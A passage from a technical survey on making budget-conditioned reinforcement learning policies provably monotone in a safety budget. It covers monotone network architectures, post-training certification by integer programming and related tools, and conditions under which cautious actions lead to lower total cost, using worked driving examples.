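Lattice models store a table of values on a grid of inputs and interpolate between them. They are monotone in the budget if every entry is at least as large as the entry one budget step below it, a condition developers can enforce during training as a set of linear inequalities. A finer grid can represent more functions, but the table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even with only two grid points per input, 20 inputs require about a million entries, so deep lattice networks combine many smaller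 tables. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes that companies have deployed lattice methods in ranking systems.

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses a separate learned curve for each connection. A list of coefficients determines each curve, and the curve rises if each coefficient is larger than the one before. Each coefficient therefore equals the previous one plus the exponential of a freely trained number, which makes the increase positive. When fitted to monotone functions of six inputs, these networks had a median squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.02 for a smoothed min-max network and 0.10 for a lattice. The same kind of network without the constraint had an error of 16,063.

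Krasnov and colleagues define their network for inputs between −1 and 1. A developer could map a budget of 0 to −1 and the loosest plausible budget to 1. The guarantee would then cover even the tightest budget an operator can set, although the developer would have to raise a remaining budget to zero if an accident had made it negative.

### A bounded network plus a straight line

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, add a straight line that is steep enough to cancel any fall in the rest of the network:

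$$f(s,b)=g(s,b)+\lambda b .$$

The network $g$ is Lipschitz-bounded, which means its output can change only by a limited amount per unit of input. If its slope in the budget always lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the slope of $f$ lies between 0 and $2\lambda$. The developer enforces the bound by limiting the sizes of the weights in each layer. The state and the budget can share all the layers.

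Limiting the weights can leave a network too flat, because ReLU has zero slope wherever it outputs zero. If the weight limit caps slopes at 1, a ReLU network can't represent $|x|$. Nolte and colleagues therefore use GroupSort, an activation that sorts numbers within small groups without changing their values. With GroupSort and a suitable weight limit, $f$ can approximate any monotone function whose slopes stay within the cap.

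The bound also applies to the state, so a small $\lambda$ would stop a car from reacting sharply to a pedestrian. With a large $\lambda$, $g$ has to cancel most of the line wherever the budget should make little difference. Rescaling the inputs helps because it sets a separate limit for each one.

The upper limit on the slope is useful in a cost critic that takes the budget as an input. If an action's estimated cost rises by at most one unit per unit of budget, an action that fits a tight budget also fits every looser one, so the sets of allowed actions stay nested.

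Sartor and colleagues compared several designs on public datasets in which only some inputs have a known direction. The tasks include predicting reoffending, heart disease and the fuel economy of cars.

| Design | Reoffending, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Fuel economy, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 89% | 10.31 |
| Min-max | 67.8% | 75% | 10.14 |
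| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 86% | 13.34 |
| Bounded network plus line | 69.3% | 90% | 7.58 |
| ReLU with sign-selected shape | 69.5% | 94% | 7.34 |

The newer designs do best, and the min-max network does poorly on heart disease. Training seems to be the cause, since a smoothed version reached 91.3 percent in the comparison by Krasnov and colleagues. None of these tasks involves a sequence of decisions.

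### The direction is fixed but the level is not

In the small ReLU network above, the order holds at every real budget, including negative ones, so an agent that has overspent its budget can't become bolder in response to an unfamiliar input. But below a budget of 2, the policy stops responding to the budget and simply outputs $h(s)$. If $h(s)$ is 12 metres per second on a crowded street, the car drives at that speed even with a budget of zero.

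Training at looser budgets can't settle the level. Suppose the data give speeds of 10, 14 and 18 at budgets of 20, 40 and 60. Both of these functions fit perfectly:

$$f_1(b)=10+0.2\,\text{ReLU}(b-20),\qquad f_2(b)=6+0.2\,b .$$

At a budget of 5, the first gives a speed of 10 and the second a speed of 7. Both are monotone, and nothing in the data favours either. Nolte and colleagues illustrate the constraint's benefit by training monotone and unconstrained networks from ten random starts on noisy data with gaps at the edges. Outside the data, the unconstrained networks behaved unpredictably, while the monotone ones never decreased.

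A developer who knows a safe speed $h_0(s)$ for a budget of zero can fix the level there by using

$$h_0(s)+f(s,b)-f(s,0).$$

This equals $h_0(s)$ at a budget of zero and is still monotone. At a budget of 5, the speed must now lie between the safe speed and the speed at 20, so the network has a lower reference point. The speed could still stay close to the upper end of that range, and the developer has to know the safe speed in every state.

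Monotonicity helps less in a cost critic, where it can miss the more dangerous errors. In the earlier example, two wrong curves matched the correct cost at every limit CCPO was trained on. At a limit of 10, where the correct cost is 9, one curve gave 24, which would make the agent too careful, and the other gave −6, which would make it reckless. A monotone critic rules out 24 because it is higher than the cost of 18 at a limit of 20, but it allows −6 because that curve rises everywhere.

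The constraint also changes how a policy learns from faulty targets. If the training targets are a speed of 6 at a limit of 10 and 4 at a limit of 20, a monotone network that minimizes squared error outputs 5 at both. This removes the reversal, but the car then drives faster than its target at the looser limit.

### Speed has an order, steering does not

A monotone network needs an output for which "lower" means "more cautious". Speed is a plausible choice, but a vector of steering and braking has no such order. If the steering angle runs from −1 for left to +1 for right, a monotone steering output would never move right when the budget falls, even if the hazard is on the left. Harder braking isn't always more cautious either, since braking hard on ice or in front of a lorry can be the riskier choice.

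The developer could make only the speed monotone in the budget and let the steering vary freely with it, but the car might then pass closer to a cyclist when the limit tightens. It is safer to have a monotone network compute a single risk level $f(s,b)$ and a second network compute the whole action from the state and that level. The budget can then affect the steering only through the level. The developer still has to check that a higher level leads to riskier actions in each state, because the monotone network guarantees only that a larger budget never lowers the level.

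Any such order can also rule out good behaviour. With a tighter budget, the best policy may overtake faster or accept a small cost now, as in the earlier driving examples. A network that is monotone in speed or in immediate cost cannot represent the corresponding behaviour.

### Random policies

A policy that picks actions at random needs an order on probability distributions. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the chosen risk score. The natural requirement is

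$$P\big(\rho(s,a)>x\mid s,b_1\big)\le P\big(\rho(s,a)>x\mid s,b_2\big)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } b_1\le b_2 .$$

This is first-order stochastic dominance again, applied to one action in one state instead of the cost of an episode.

A policy whose average action grows more cautious as the budget tightens can still become more likely to take risky actions, because the spread of its actions may also change. Suppose a car draws its speed from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 at a tight budget, and a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 2 at a loose one. The chance of exceeding 60 is 16 percent at the tight budget and almost zero at the loose one. If the standard deviation does not depend on the budget, a monotone mean is sufficient.

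For a list of actions numbered from most cautious to riskiest, the developer can build the cumulative probabilities directly:

$$P(\text{action}\le k\mid s,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_k(s)-f(s,b))}},\qquad \theta_1(s)<\theta_2(s)<\dots$$

A higher $f$ shifts probability towards riskier actions, so if $f$ never decreases as the budget grows, the policy never becomes less cautious as the budget tightens. For example, a car might stay behind a lorry, overtake when the road clears or overtake at once, with thresholds $\theta_1=0$ and $\theta_2=2$. If $f$ is 1 at a budget of 20, the probabilities of these actions are 27, 46 and 27 percent, respectively. If $f$ falls to −1 at a budget of 5, they are 73, 22 and 5 percent.

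For continuous actions, a network can take a random number between 0 and 1 as an extra input and have an output that never decreases as the budget grows. With the same random number, the agent's action is then never riskier at the tighter budget. Matching two distributions by rank uses the same idea. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes this matching as one way to model how a patient who received one dose of a drug would have responded to another.

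### Monotone networks already used in reinforcement learning

*A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2025) describes a monotone policy for a server that chooses which of several queues to serve. A monotone network scores each queue from its length and service rate, and the server is more likely to choose queues with higher scores. Lengthening one queue raises only that queue's score, so the probability of serving it never falls. The network's weights are exponentials, which keeps them positive, and its activation is a ReLU capped at a maximum, so it is not limited to convex functions.

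On single environments, this switch-type network performed as well as an ordinary one after training and needed less data to reach that level. Wigmore and colleagues then trained each type on five environments and tested it on 95 new ones. They measured cost relative to a standard rule, so a value below 1 means the network did better than the rule.

| Task and environments | Ordinary network | Switch-type network |
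|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, 5 used in training | 6.90 | 0.86 |
| Scheduling, 95 new | 33.7 | 0.87 |
| Routing, 5 used in training | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Routing, 95 new | 1.03 | 0.63 |

The ordinary network's average of 33.7 comes mainly from 19 environments where it did very badly, often because queues grew without limit. Without those, its average was 1.20, still well above the switch-type network's 0.87. This is good evidence that a correct order can prevent failures in unfamiliar situations. But the new environments came from the same range of arrival and service rates as the training ones, so the test required little extrapolation.

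The same construction wouldn't guarantee that a policy grows more cautious as its safety budget tightens, because the budget enters the score of every action. If a larger budget raises all the scores equally, the probabilities don't change. The scores of riskier actions would have to rise by more than those of safer ones.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic-aware Transmission Scheduling*, built a monotone critic for a system that decides which sensors may transmit over a few wireless channels. They proved that, under the best policy, expected future reward never rises when a sensor's last update gets older or a channel gets worse. They built this ordering into the critic by restricting the signs of the weights on the path from the state input, while leaving those on the path from the action input unrestricted.

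With six sensors and three channels, the version with the built-in order had an average error 15 percent lower than two versions that used penalties. With 14 sensors and seven channels, the built-in version didn't converge, while the penalty versions cut the error by 30 percent compared with an ordinary critic. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the monotone critic's single hidden layer. They had avoided deep lattice networks because these were complex and took a lot of computation, and the ReLU designs of Sartor and colleagues came later. Chen and colleagues also left the policy network unrestricted, so even a perfectly ordered critic did not guarantee an ordered policy.

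None of these systems takes a safety budget as an input. The controller that Alavi and colleagues train is also monotone, but in the state. The budget-conditioned agents described earlier, including CDT, CCPO and BCRL, use policy networks that are not constrained to be monotone in the budget. So none of these works contains a policy that is monotone in a safety budget by construction, or measures how much that constraint would reduce reward.

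### The objection that monotone networks learn badly

Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, considered monotone networks for deciding how much stock to order but chose not to use them. They knew which direction to enforce, since the best order size falls as existing stock rises. They argue that the constraints on weights and activations "reduce the expressiveness of the network, or are difficult to train", but they do not test this.

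The objection fits the older designs but is less convincing against later ones. Non-negative weights with ReLU restrict the network to convex functions, min-max networks train slowly, and Chen and colleagues' shallow critic failed on the larger system. However, Nolte and colleagues trained their bounded networks on standard image datasets with randomly assigned labels and reached 100 percent training accuracy, which requires great flexibility in the unconstrained inputs. Training took 100,000 passes through the data, so the result shows what the networks can represent but doesn't show that they learn quickly. Wigmore and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In the environments where both policies trained, their monotone policy matched an ordinary one and learned faster.

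Maggiar and colleagues also object that monotonicity is only part of what they know about good orders. One extra unit in stock should reduce the order by at most one unit, and stock that will arrive later should affect the order more than stock that will arrive sooner. Nolte and colleagues' design can enforce the one-unit limit because it bounds the slope from above and below, but it does not rank the effects of different inputs.

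Maggiar and colleagues instead penalise violations at the states the agent visits in training. They trained policies on 2013 grocery sales from Ecuador that included no Christmas period, then tested them on later years that included Christmas peaks and the 2016 earthquake. Among 200 policies trained on 1,000 products each, the median reward was 2,198 without the penalty and 2,200 with it. But the mean without the penalty was about −735,000, because some policies failed catastrophically. In one case, the earthquake pushed stock outside its usual range, and the policy ordered more and more as stock piled up. The mean reported with the penalty is identical to the median without it, which suggests a copying error. However, a histogram shows fewer very poor results with the penalty.

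For the product that Maggiar and colleagues plotted, the policies with and without the penalty made similar decisions at ordinary stock levels, so tests within the usual range would not have revealed the difference. The penalty made such failures rarer, but Maggiar and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing at states the agent did not visit in training. A monotone network would still have kept the order at those states.

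## Certified monotonic networks: checking a policy after training

Monotone architectures need no check, but they restrict how a developer can build the network. The alternative is to train an ordinary network and then have a computer prove that it is monotone in the budget or find a case where it isn't. Suppose the policy outputs one number $f(s,b)$ for which lower means more cautious, such as a car's speed. Let $S$ be the set of states to cover and $B$ the loosest budget. The query is:

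$$\text{are there } s\in S \text{ and } 0\le b_1<b_2\le B \text{ with } f(s,b_1)>f(s,b_2)\,?$$

If the answer is no, the developer has a certificate for every state and budget in the region, including untested ones. If it is yes, the computer returns a state and two budgets that the developer can inspect.

### A violation in a network with three units

Suppose a network sets a car's speed from the traffic density $s$, which runs from 0 (empty road) to 1 (crowded road), and the budget $b$:

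$$f(s,b)=2+0.2\,\text{ReLU}(b+10)+0.5\,\text{ReLU}(10s-b)-0.1\,\text{ReLU}(b-40).$$

The developer trained it on budgets from 20 to 60, but operators may set any budget from 0 to 60.

| Budget | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, empty road | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Speed, crowded road | 9 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 |

On a crowded road, the car drives at 9 with a budget of 0 and at 6 with a budget of 10. An extra test at a budget of 10 would not reveal this reversal, because 6 is correctly below the speed of 8 at a budget of 20. The second ReLU unit causes the reversal. It is on only when $b<10s$, so it was off throughout training and was never corrected.

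### Turning the network into an integer programme

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, check a network through its slope in the chosen input. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so it is monotone if its slope is at least zero on every piece. The slope depends only on which units are on. Let $z_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. In the example,

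$$\text{slope}=0.2\,z_1-0.5\,z_2-0.1\,z_3 .$$

The units can't switch on and off in every combination, so each $z_i$ has to agree with the state and budget. Let $p_i$ be the number that enters unit $i$, and let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be its lowest and highest values in the region. Two linear constraints enforce the agreement:

$$p_i\le u_i z_i,\qquad p_i\ge l_i(1-z_i).$$

For the second unit, $p_2=10s-b$ ranges from −60 to 10. The constraints force $10s-b$ to be at least zero if $z_2=1$ and at most zero if $z_2=0$. Finding the least slope $U$ is now a mixed-integer linear programme, a problem of minimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers handle such problems. If $U\ge 0$, the network is monotone throughout the region.

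In the example, $U=-0.3$, which occurs when the first two units are on. The second and third units are never on together, since one needs a budget below 10 and the other a budget above 40, so $U$ is higher than the −0.4 obtained by adding up all the negative terms.

The developer can repair the network by reducing the 0.5 weight to 0.15. The smallest slope becomes $0.2-0.15=0.05$, so the network passes. Its speeds at the trained budgets stay the same, but on a crowded road its speed at a budget of 0 falls from 9 to 5.5.

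A lower bound on $U$ is often enough. If the solver lets the $z_i$ take fractional values between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear programme, which is much faster to solve and gives such a bound. In the repaired network, the first unit's input is never below 10, so the unit is on throughout the region and the solver can fix $z_1=1$ beforehand. Letting $z_2$ and $z_3$ be fractional then gives a lower bound of 0.025 on the slope, which proves monotonicity because it is positive. When the bound is negative, the solver splits the problem into one case with a unit on and another with it off, and computes a bound for each.

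A solver can also answer the original query, with two budgets. The developer encodes two copies of the network that share a state but have separate budgets, and maximizes $f(s,b_1)-f(s,b_2)$. For the unrepaired network, the maximum is 3, at $s=1$ with budgets of 0 and 10. This version gives the size of the worst reversal as well as its location.

### Training until the network passes

Liu and colleagues combine the check with a penalty during training. At each training step they draw 1,024 random points from the whole input region and add to the usual loss

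$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\,-\frac{\partial f}{\partial b}\Big)^2\Big].$$

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* starts with a penalty weight of $\lambda=1$. If the trained network fails the check, the method multiplies $\lambda$ by 10 and trains again. In the three-unit example, about one random point in twelve falls where the slope is negative, so the penalty would act on the faulty unit. A penalty applied only at the recorded budgets of 20 and above would never act on that unit.

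Networks trained this way tended to end with a least slope slightly below zero, so Liu and colleagues added a small margin. (The formula they print for it has the wrong sign, since it stops penalizing slopes that are slightly negative.)

Deep networks are harder to check because the slope depends on every path from the input to the output. With three hidden layers of 20 units, a direct encoding of the slope needs $20^3=8{,}000$ extra variables. Liu and colleagues divide the network into pairs of layers and check each pair separately. If every pair is monotone, so is the whole network. A monotone network can still fail this check, because two decreasing pairs can combine into an increasing network, so Liu and colleagues also apply the penalty to each pair. They connect the monotone inputs to only half of the units in every second layer so that the output can depend freely on the other inputs.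 The two-copy query doesn't encode each path separately, so it needs only 120 on-off variables for the same three-layer network, 60 for each copy, but it may still take a long time to solve.

Checking a two-layer network with 100 hidden units took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 processor cores. The results below come from four public datasets, used to predict whether a person will reoffend, how many comments a blog post will get, whether a borrower will default and whether a chest X-ray shows disease.

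| Task | Certified network | Deep lattice | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, accuracy | 68.8% | 67.9% | 67.3% |
| Blog comments, error | 0.158 | 0.161 | 0.168 |
| Loan default, accuracy | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Chest X-ray, accuracy | 66.3% | 65.4% | 64.7% |

The differences are small, and on loans they are within the margin of error. On X-rays, the advantage came from training the part of the network that processes the image. When Liu and colleagues froze that part, accuracy fell to 62.3 percent, below every alternative they tested. Later monotone architectures have reached similar accuracy. On the reoffending data, the ReLU design of Sartor and colleagues was slightly more accurate and needed no check after training.

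A network can be certified as monotonic even if some of its weights are negative. In one certified network, the product of the weights was negative along 42,972 of 100,000 paths from a monotone input to the output, so checking the signs of the weights would not have proved it monotone.

### COMET: learning from violating pairs

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) presents COMET, a tool that searches directly for violations of monotonicity. COMET uses a solver that decides whether a set of logical conditions and linear inequalities can all hold at once. COMET encodes each ReLU as two linear rules, one for positive inputs and one for all others. The solver always finds a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity if one exists.

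Ordinary training produced many violations. On a dataset of car fuel economy, 53 percent of the test cars had a violation when only the engine displacement changed. On a heart disease dataset with two monotone inputs, the figure was 99 percent.

Searching all pairs is slow. It took 48 minutes to find the worst pair for one input of the fuel economy network, which had three layers of 12 units. COMET therefore fixes one training example at a time and searches only over changes to the monotone inputs. It adds the worst violations to the training data with new labels and retrains the network. For a numerical output, the label is the average of the network's predictions at the example and its violations. This removed 62 percent of the violations on the test data on average, but it eliminated them for only one input of one dataset.

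Averaging is a poor choice for a safety budget. In the unrepaired car network, the speed on a crowded road is 8 at a budget of 20 and 9 at a budget of 0. COMET would label both points 8.5, which raises the car's speed at a budget of 20. A developer could instead label both points with the lower speed, 8.

Because retraining guarantees nothing, COMET also corrects the output when the network is in use. It offers two corrections, called envelopes:

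$$f_{\text{low}}(s,b)=\min_{b\le b'\le B} f(s,b'),\qquad f_{\text{up}}(s,b)=\max_{0\le b'\le b} f(s,b').$$

Both are monotone for any network. Lowering the budget adds candidates to the minimum and removes candidates from the maximum, and neither change can increase the result. They affect safety very differently, as the car on a crowded road shows.

| Budget | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
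| Original network | 9 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Lower envelope | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Upper envelope | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Repaired network | 5.5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 |

The upper envelope restores the order by making the car faster at budgets of 10 and 20. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better, which makes sense for predicting fuel economy. For a safety budget, the developer should always use the lower envelope, because it never raises the speed. However, it can't make the car slower at a budget of 0 than at a budget of 10 if the network never outputs a lower speed.

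Each correction took up to a few seconds, too slow for a car that chooses actions many times a second. But a single budget doesn't require a general solver. In a fixed state, the graph of speed against $b$ is made of connected straight segments, so a program can find the minimum speed by evaluating only the segments' endpoints.

The correction did not reduce accuracy on the fuel economy or heart disease data. On fuel economy, with three monotone inputs, squared error fell from 9.33 for the ordinary network to 8.81 for COMET with retraining and an envelope. On heart disease, accuracy rose from 85 to 86 percent. Sartor and colleagues' architecture later did better on both. On this evidence, accuracy is no longer a reason to check a network after training rather than build monotonicity into it. Checking remains useful for networks that already exist and for architectures that have no monotone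 version.

### Networks with smooth activations

Networks with smooth activations such as tanh, an S-shaped curve, have no linear pieces to enumerate. In *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024) present LipVor, an algorithm for these networks. It measures the slope at a point and uses a limit $L$ on how quickly the slope can change. A positive slope $g$ at that point guarantees that the slope stays positive inside a ball of radius $g/L$ around it. LipVor adds points until the balls cover the whole region or it finds a point where the slope is too low. To check coverage, it divides the region into cells, each containing the locations closest to one point, and tests whether each ball covers its cell.

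Polo-Molina and colleagues derive $L$ from the network's weights. For a network with ten tanh units that predicted the temperature of a heated rod, $L$ was 17.58, so a slope of 0.5 covered a radius of only 0.03. The first version of this network failed, with 66 percent of the region certified and 36 violations found after 700 steps. The researchers trained it further at those points, and LipVor then certified it in 581 steps. LipVor certified a second network, which scored job candidates from four test results, in 423 steps.

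LipVor's maximum number of steps grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it suits small networks with few inputs. It also requires the slope to stay above some positive number. A car waiting at a red light should have zero speed whatever its budget, so a correct policy has zero slope there and LipVor can't certify it. The integer programme can certify such a policy because it accepts $U=0$.

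Liu and colleagues describe another approach for smooth activations. They replace the activation's slope with a staircase that lies below or above it, depending on the sign of the weights, and then solve an integer programme as before. Finer steps give a tighter bound but need more variables.

### Which budgets and states the proof covers

Solvers need no training data, so the region they check can include budgets tighter than any the agent has met. The repaired car network is certified for all budgets from 0 to 60, although it never trained on budgets below 20. The certificate guarantees that tightening the budget within this range never raises the speed the network chooses in any given state. It doesn't guarantee that the speed of 5.5 at a budget of 0 is low enough.

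The certificate does not apply outside the region. Suppose accidents leave the repaired car with a remaining budget of −30. The first unit is then off and the second is on, so the slope is −0.15. On a crowded road the car drives at 8, compared with 5.5 at a budget of 0, and it speeds up as its budget falls further.

A developer can cover every real-valued budget by also checking the outermost linear pieces. For a network with one hidden layer, this takes two sums. At very low budgets, only the units with a negative weight on the budget are on, and in the example their slopes add up to −0.15. At very high budgets, only the units with a positive weight are on, and their slopes add up to $0.2-0.1=0.1$. The developer can therefore safely extend the certified region upwards but not downwards. A simpler fix is again to raise negative remaining budgets to zero, which keeps every input inside the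 certified region.

The check also needs a defined region of states. A box of separate ranges for speed, distance and traffic density includes combinations that never occur, and a violation there may be harmless. The developer can exclude them with further linear constraints, but a mistake in those constraints can leave real situations unchecked. Checking only a handful of states can also miss violations. Liu and colleagues show a network for the reoffending data whose output rose correctly when each of four monotone inputs was varied alone from a particular person's record. Changing inputs together produced a violation. The same could happen to a policy with separate collision and battery budgets.

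### Certifying a stand-in for risk

A policy that chooses from a list of actions has no speed to certify. The developer might instead certify the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions, which is smooth and easy to bound. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) gives an example in which this total rises while the agent's behaviour becomes unsafe.

| | Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Unsafe action | Total safe | Most likely action |
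|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | safe |
| Second policy | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | unsafe |

After training, many agents always take their most likely action. Suppose the first row is such an agent's output at a budget of 40 and the second its output at 20. The change would pass a certificate for the total, since the safe share rises from 0.60 to 0.61. But the agent switches from a safe action to the unsafe one, because the safe probability is now spread more evenly over two actions. For an agent that samples its actions from these probabilities, the total would be the right measure, and the change would be a slight improvement.

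Anisimov and colleagues use a threshold to avoid the problem. If there are $M$ safe actions and their total probability exceeds $M/(M+1)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(M+1)$, while the unsafe actions together have less than that. The most likely action must therefore be safe. With two safe actions the threshold is two thirds, which neither policy reaches. A total below the threshold doesn't determine whether the most likely action is safe, as the first policy shows.

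For a budget-conditioned policy, the developer can check whether there is any state in which the most likely action at $b_1$ is riskier than the most likely action at $b_2$. The network computes a score for each action, then converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the check needs only linear comparisons between scores. With three actions ranked by risk, the check splits into three cases, one for each pair in which the action at $b_1$ is riskier than the action at $b_2$.

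A certificate also applies only to the exact weights that the solver checked, so any further training invalidates it. SafeAdapt, a method from Anisimov and colleagues, addresses this problem for a different safety property. It computes a range for each weight within which the most likely action stays safe, and keeps later training inside those ranges. In a small grid world with holes in the ice, ordinary retraining on a new layout left the agent safe in 88 percent of the original layout's dangerous states, while SafeAdapt kept it safe in all of them. The method needs a finite list of states and the unsafe actions in each. Similar ranges could preserve monotonicity in the budget, though none of these papers tests this.

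### How large a network the tools can handle

Checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic in one input is co-NP-complete, as Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. A violation is quick to confirm once someone finds it, but no known algorithm can quickly rule out violations for every network. Checking monotonicity is as hard as the more common problem of proving that small changes to an input can't alter a network's output, so the same solvers apply. With sigmoid activations, it is at least as hard as deciding general statements about polynomials over the real numbers. Wurm therefore considers monotone architectures and repair during training reasonable responses.

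An annual competition tests the tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 queries in total. The developers of the second-placed tool, vibecheck, built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

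The 2026 competition added a monotonicity benchmark based on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 50 queries on 31 networks. The standard ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The tools had an average of about 100 seconds per query. A new version of the competition's query language allows several copies of a network in one query, which the two-budget question requires, so a developer can now write that question in a standard format and give it to several tools.

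The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but it is an image classifier, and queries about those typically concern small changes to one picture. Monotonicity has to hold over the whole range of states, which is much harder to prove. Checking two copies of a robot policy with two hidden layers of 256 units, a common size, requires 1,024 on-off variables. In 2020, Liu and colleagues considered problems with about 1,000 such variables impractical to solve exactly. Newer tools bound many cases at once on graphics processors and can often settle a query without solving it exactly, so the practical limit depends on the particular network.

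The 2026 competition's main benchmark for vision transformers uses networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Two other benchmarks include larger transformers, but with only four or five inputs. Polo-Molina and colleagues leave transformers to future work. An agent such as Constrained Decision Transformer is also more complicated to check because it reads the last ten steps and receives a remaining budget with each one. Lowering the starting budget by 5 would lower all ten of those inputs by 5 for the same history, so the query must shift them together and keep the requested reward fixed. This condition is still linear, but the region to check now includes every possible ten-step history.

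A tool can report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, does this when a search by sampling and optimization finds no violation, and its developer calls such results unsound. Even a sound proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that rounding can change the verdict for inputs very close to the boundary. A reversal of a billionth of a metre per second is harmless, but rounding could also change which of two nearly tied actions has the higher score. Requiring a small positive margin between the scores would prevent this.

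### Budgets that change during an episode

The certificate compares two budgets in the same state, so it applies directly when an operator tightens the limit while the car is driving. The car's next speed is no higher than it would have been under the old limit.

The certificate doesn't put whole episodes in order. As with exact solutions, a car with a looser starting limit may use more budget early on and reach a junction with less left than a car with a tighter starting limit. The certificate then guarantees that the car with the tighter starting limit drives at least as fast as the other at that junction. Both cars obey the certified order, but which one has the higher total cost depends on how the road and traffic respond to their actions.

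## Monotone dynamics: from cautious actions to safer outcomes

Even a car with a certified policy can incur a higher cost per episode when its budget tightens, because each action also affects which states come next. Suppose the car must cross a dangerous junction 30 metres wide. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, each second in the junction adds $0.5+0.05v$ to the cost, since faster crashes do more harm.

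| Budget | Speed | Cost per second | Seconds in the junction | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.75 | 6 | 4.5 |

Tightening the budget slows the car and lowers its cost per second, but the car then spends twice as long in the junction, so its total cost rises by half.

Caution can also postpone danger. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (Sontag, 2025) describes this effect in the standard epidemic model. Faster transmission causes more infections at first, but it leaves fewer people who can still catch the disease, which slows the spread later. Reducing transmission can therefore lead to more people being infected in a later month than would have been otherwise.

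### When ordered actions give ordered costs

Let $x_t$ describe how dangerous the state is at step $t$. The next state is $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t,w_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action and $w_t$ a random event, such as another driver braking. The step costs $c(x_t,a_t)$, and the policy chooses $a_t=\pi(x_t,b)$ with a budget input $b$ that stays the same throughout the episode. Total cost never rises when the budget falls if three conditions hold:

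1. **Monotone dynamics and cost.** The next state and the cost never fall when the state or the action rises.
2. **Monotone policy.** In any given state, the action never falls when the budget rises.
3. **No overshoot.** With the policy in control, a higher state never leads to a lower next state or a lower cost. In symbols, $F_b(x,w)=f(x,\pi(x,b),w)$ and $G_b(x)=c(x,\pi(x,b))$ never fall as $x$ rises.

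To prove this, take two budgets $b_1<b_2$ and run one episode at each, with the same starting state and the same random events. Let $x_t$ be the states at the tighter budget and $y_t$ those at the looser one. They start equal, and if $x_t\le y_t$ at some step, then

$$x_{t+1}=F_{b_1}(x_t,w_t)\le F_{b_1}(y_t,w_t)\le F_{b_2}(y_t,w_t)=y_{t+1}.$$

The first inequality holds because the policy doesn't overshoot. The second holds because, in the same state, the looser budget gives an action at least as high and therefore a next state at least as high. By induction, the state under the looser budget is at least as high at every step of the episode. The same argument with $G$ in place of $F$ shows that the cost of each step, and therefore of the episode, is no higher under the tighter budget.

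The proof uses the no-overshoot condition only at $b_1$. If it changed the budget before the state, it would use the condition only at $b_2$, so the developer has to establish the condition for just one of the two budgets.

This result is stronger than an ordering of average costs. Under every sequence of random events, the total cost is no higher with the tighter budget, so it is also no more likely to exceed any given level. Tightening the budget therefore cannot lower the average cost while making a disaster more likely, a reversal that can otherwise occur even with an exact solver.

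When the state has several variables, $x\le y$ means that every variable is at most as high in $x$ as in $y$. Control theorists call a system monotone if it preserves this order over time. Angeli and Sontag's *Monotone Control Systems* extended the idea to systems with inputs, where higher starting states and higher inputs must never lead to lower states later.

The junction breaks the first condition. If $x$ is the car's position, a higher speed gives a higher next position, but cost doesn't rise with position because it drops to zero beyond the junction. If $x$ is instead the distance left to cross, a higher speed lowers the next state.

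The fixed budget input also matters. Agents such as Constrained Decision Transformer instead subtract each cost from their budget as they go, which makes the running total of cost part of the state. A higher total leaves a smaller budget, which leads to a more cautious action and a lower next state, so the no-overshoot condition generally fails.

### A policy that brakes must not overshoot

A sensible policy becomes more cautious when the state gets worse, so $\partial\pi/\partial x$ is usually negative. For smooth functions, the no-overshoot condition is

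$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial x}\ge 0,\qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial c}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial x}\ge 0 .$$

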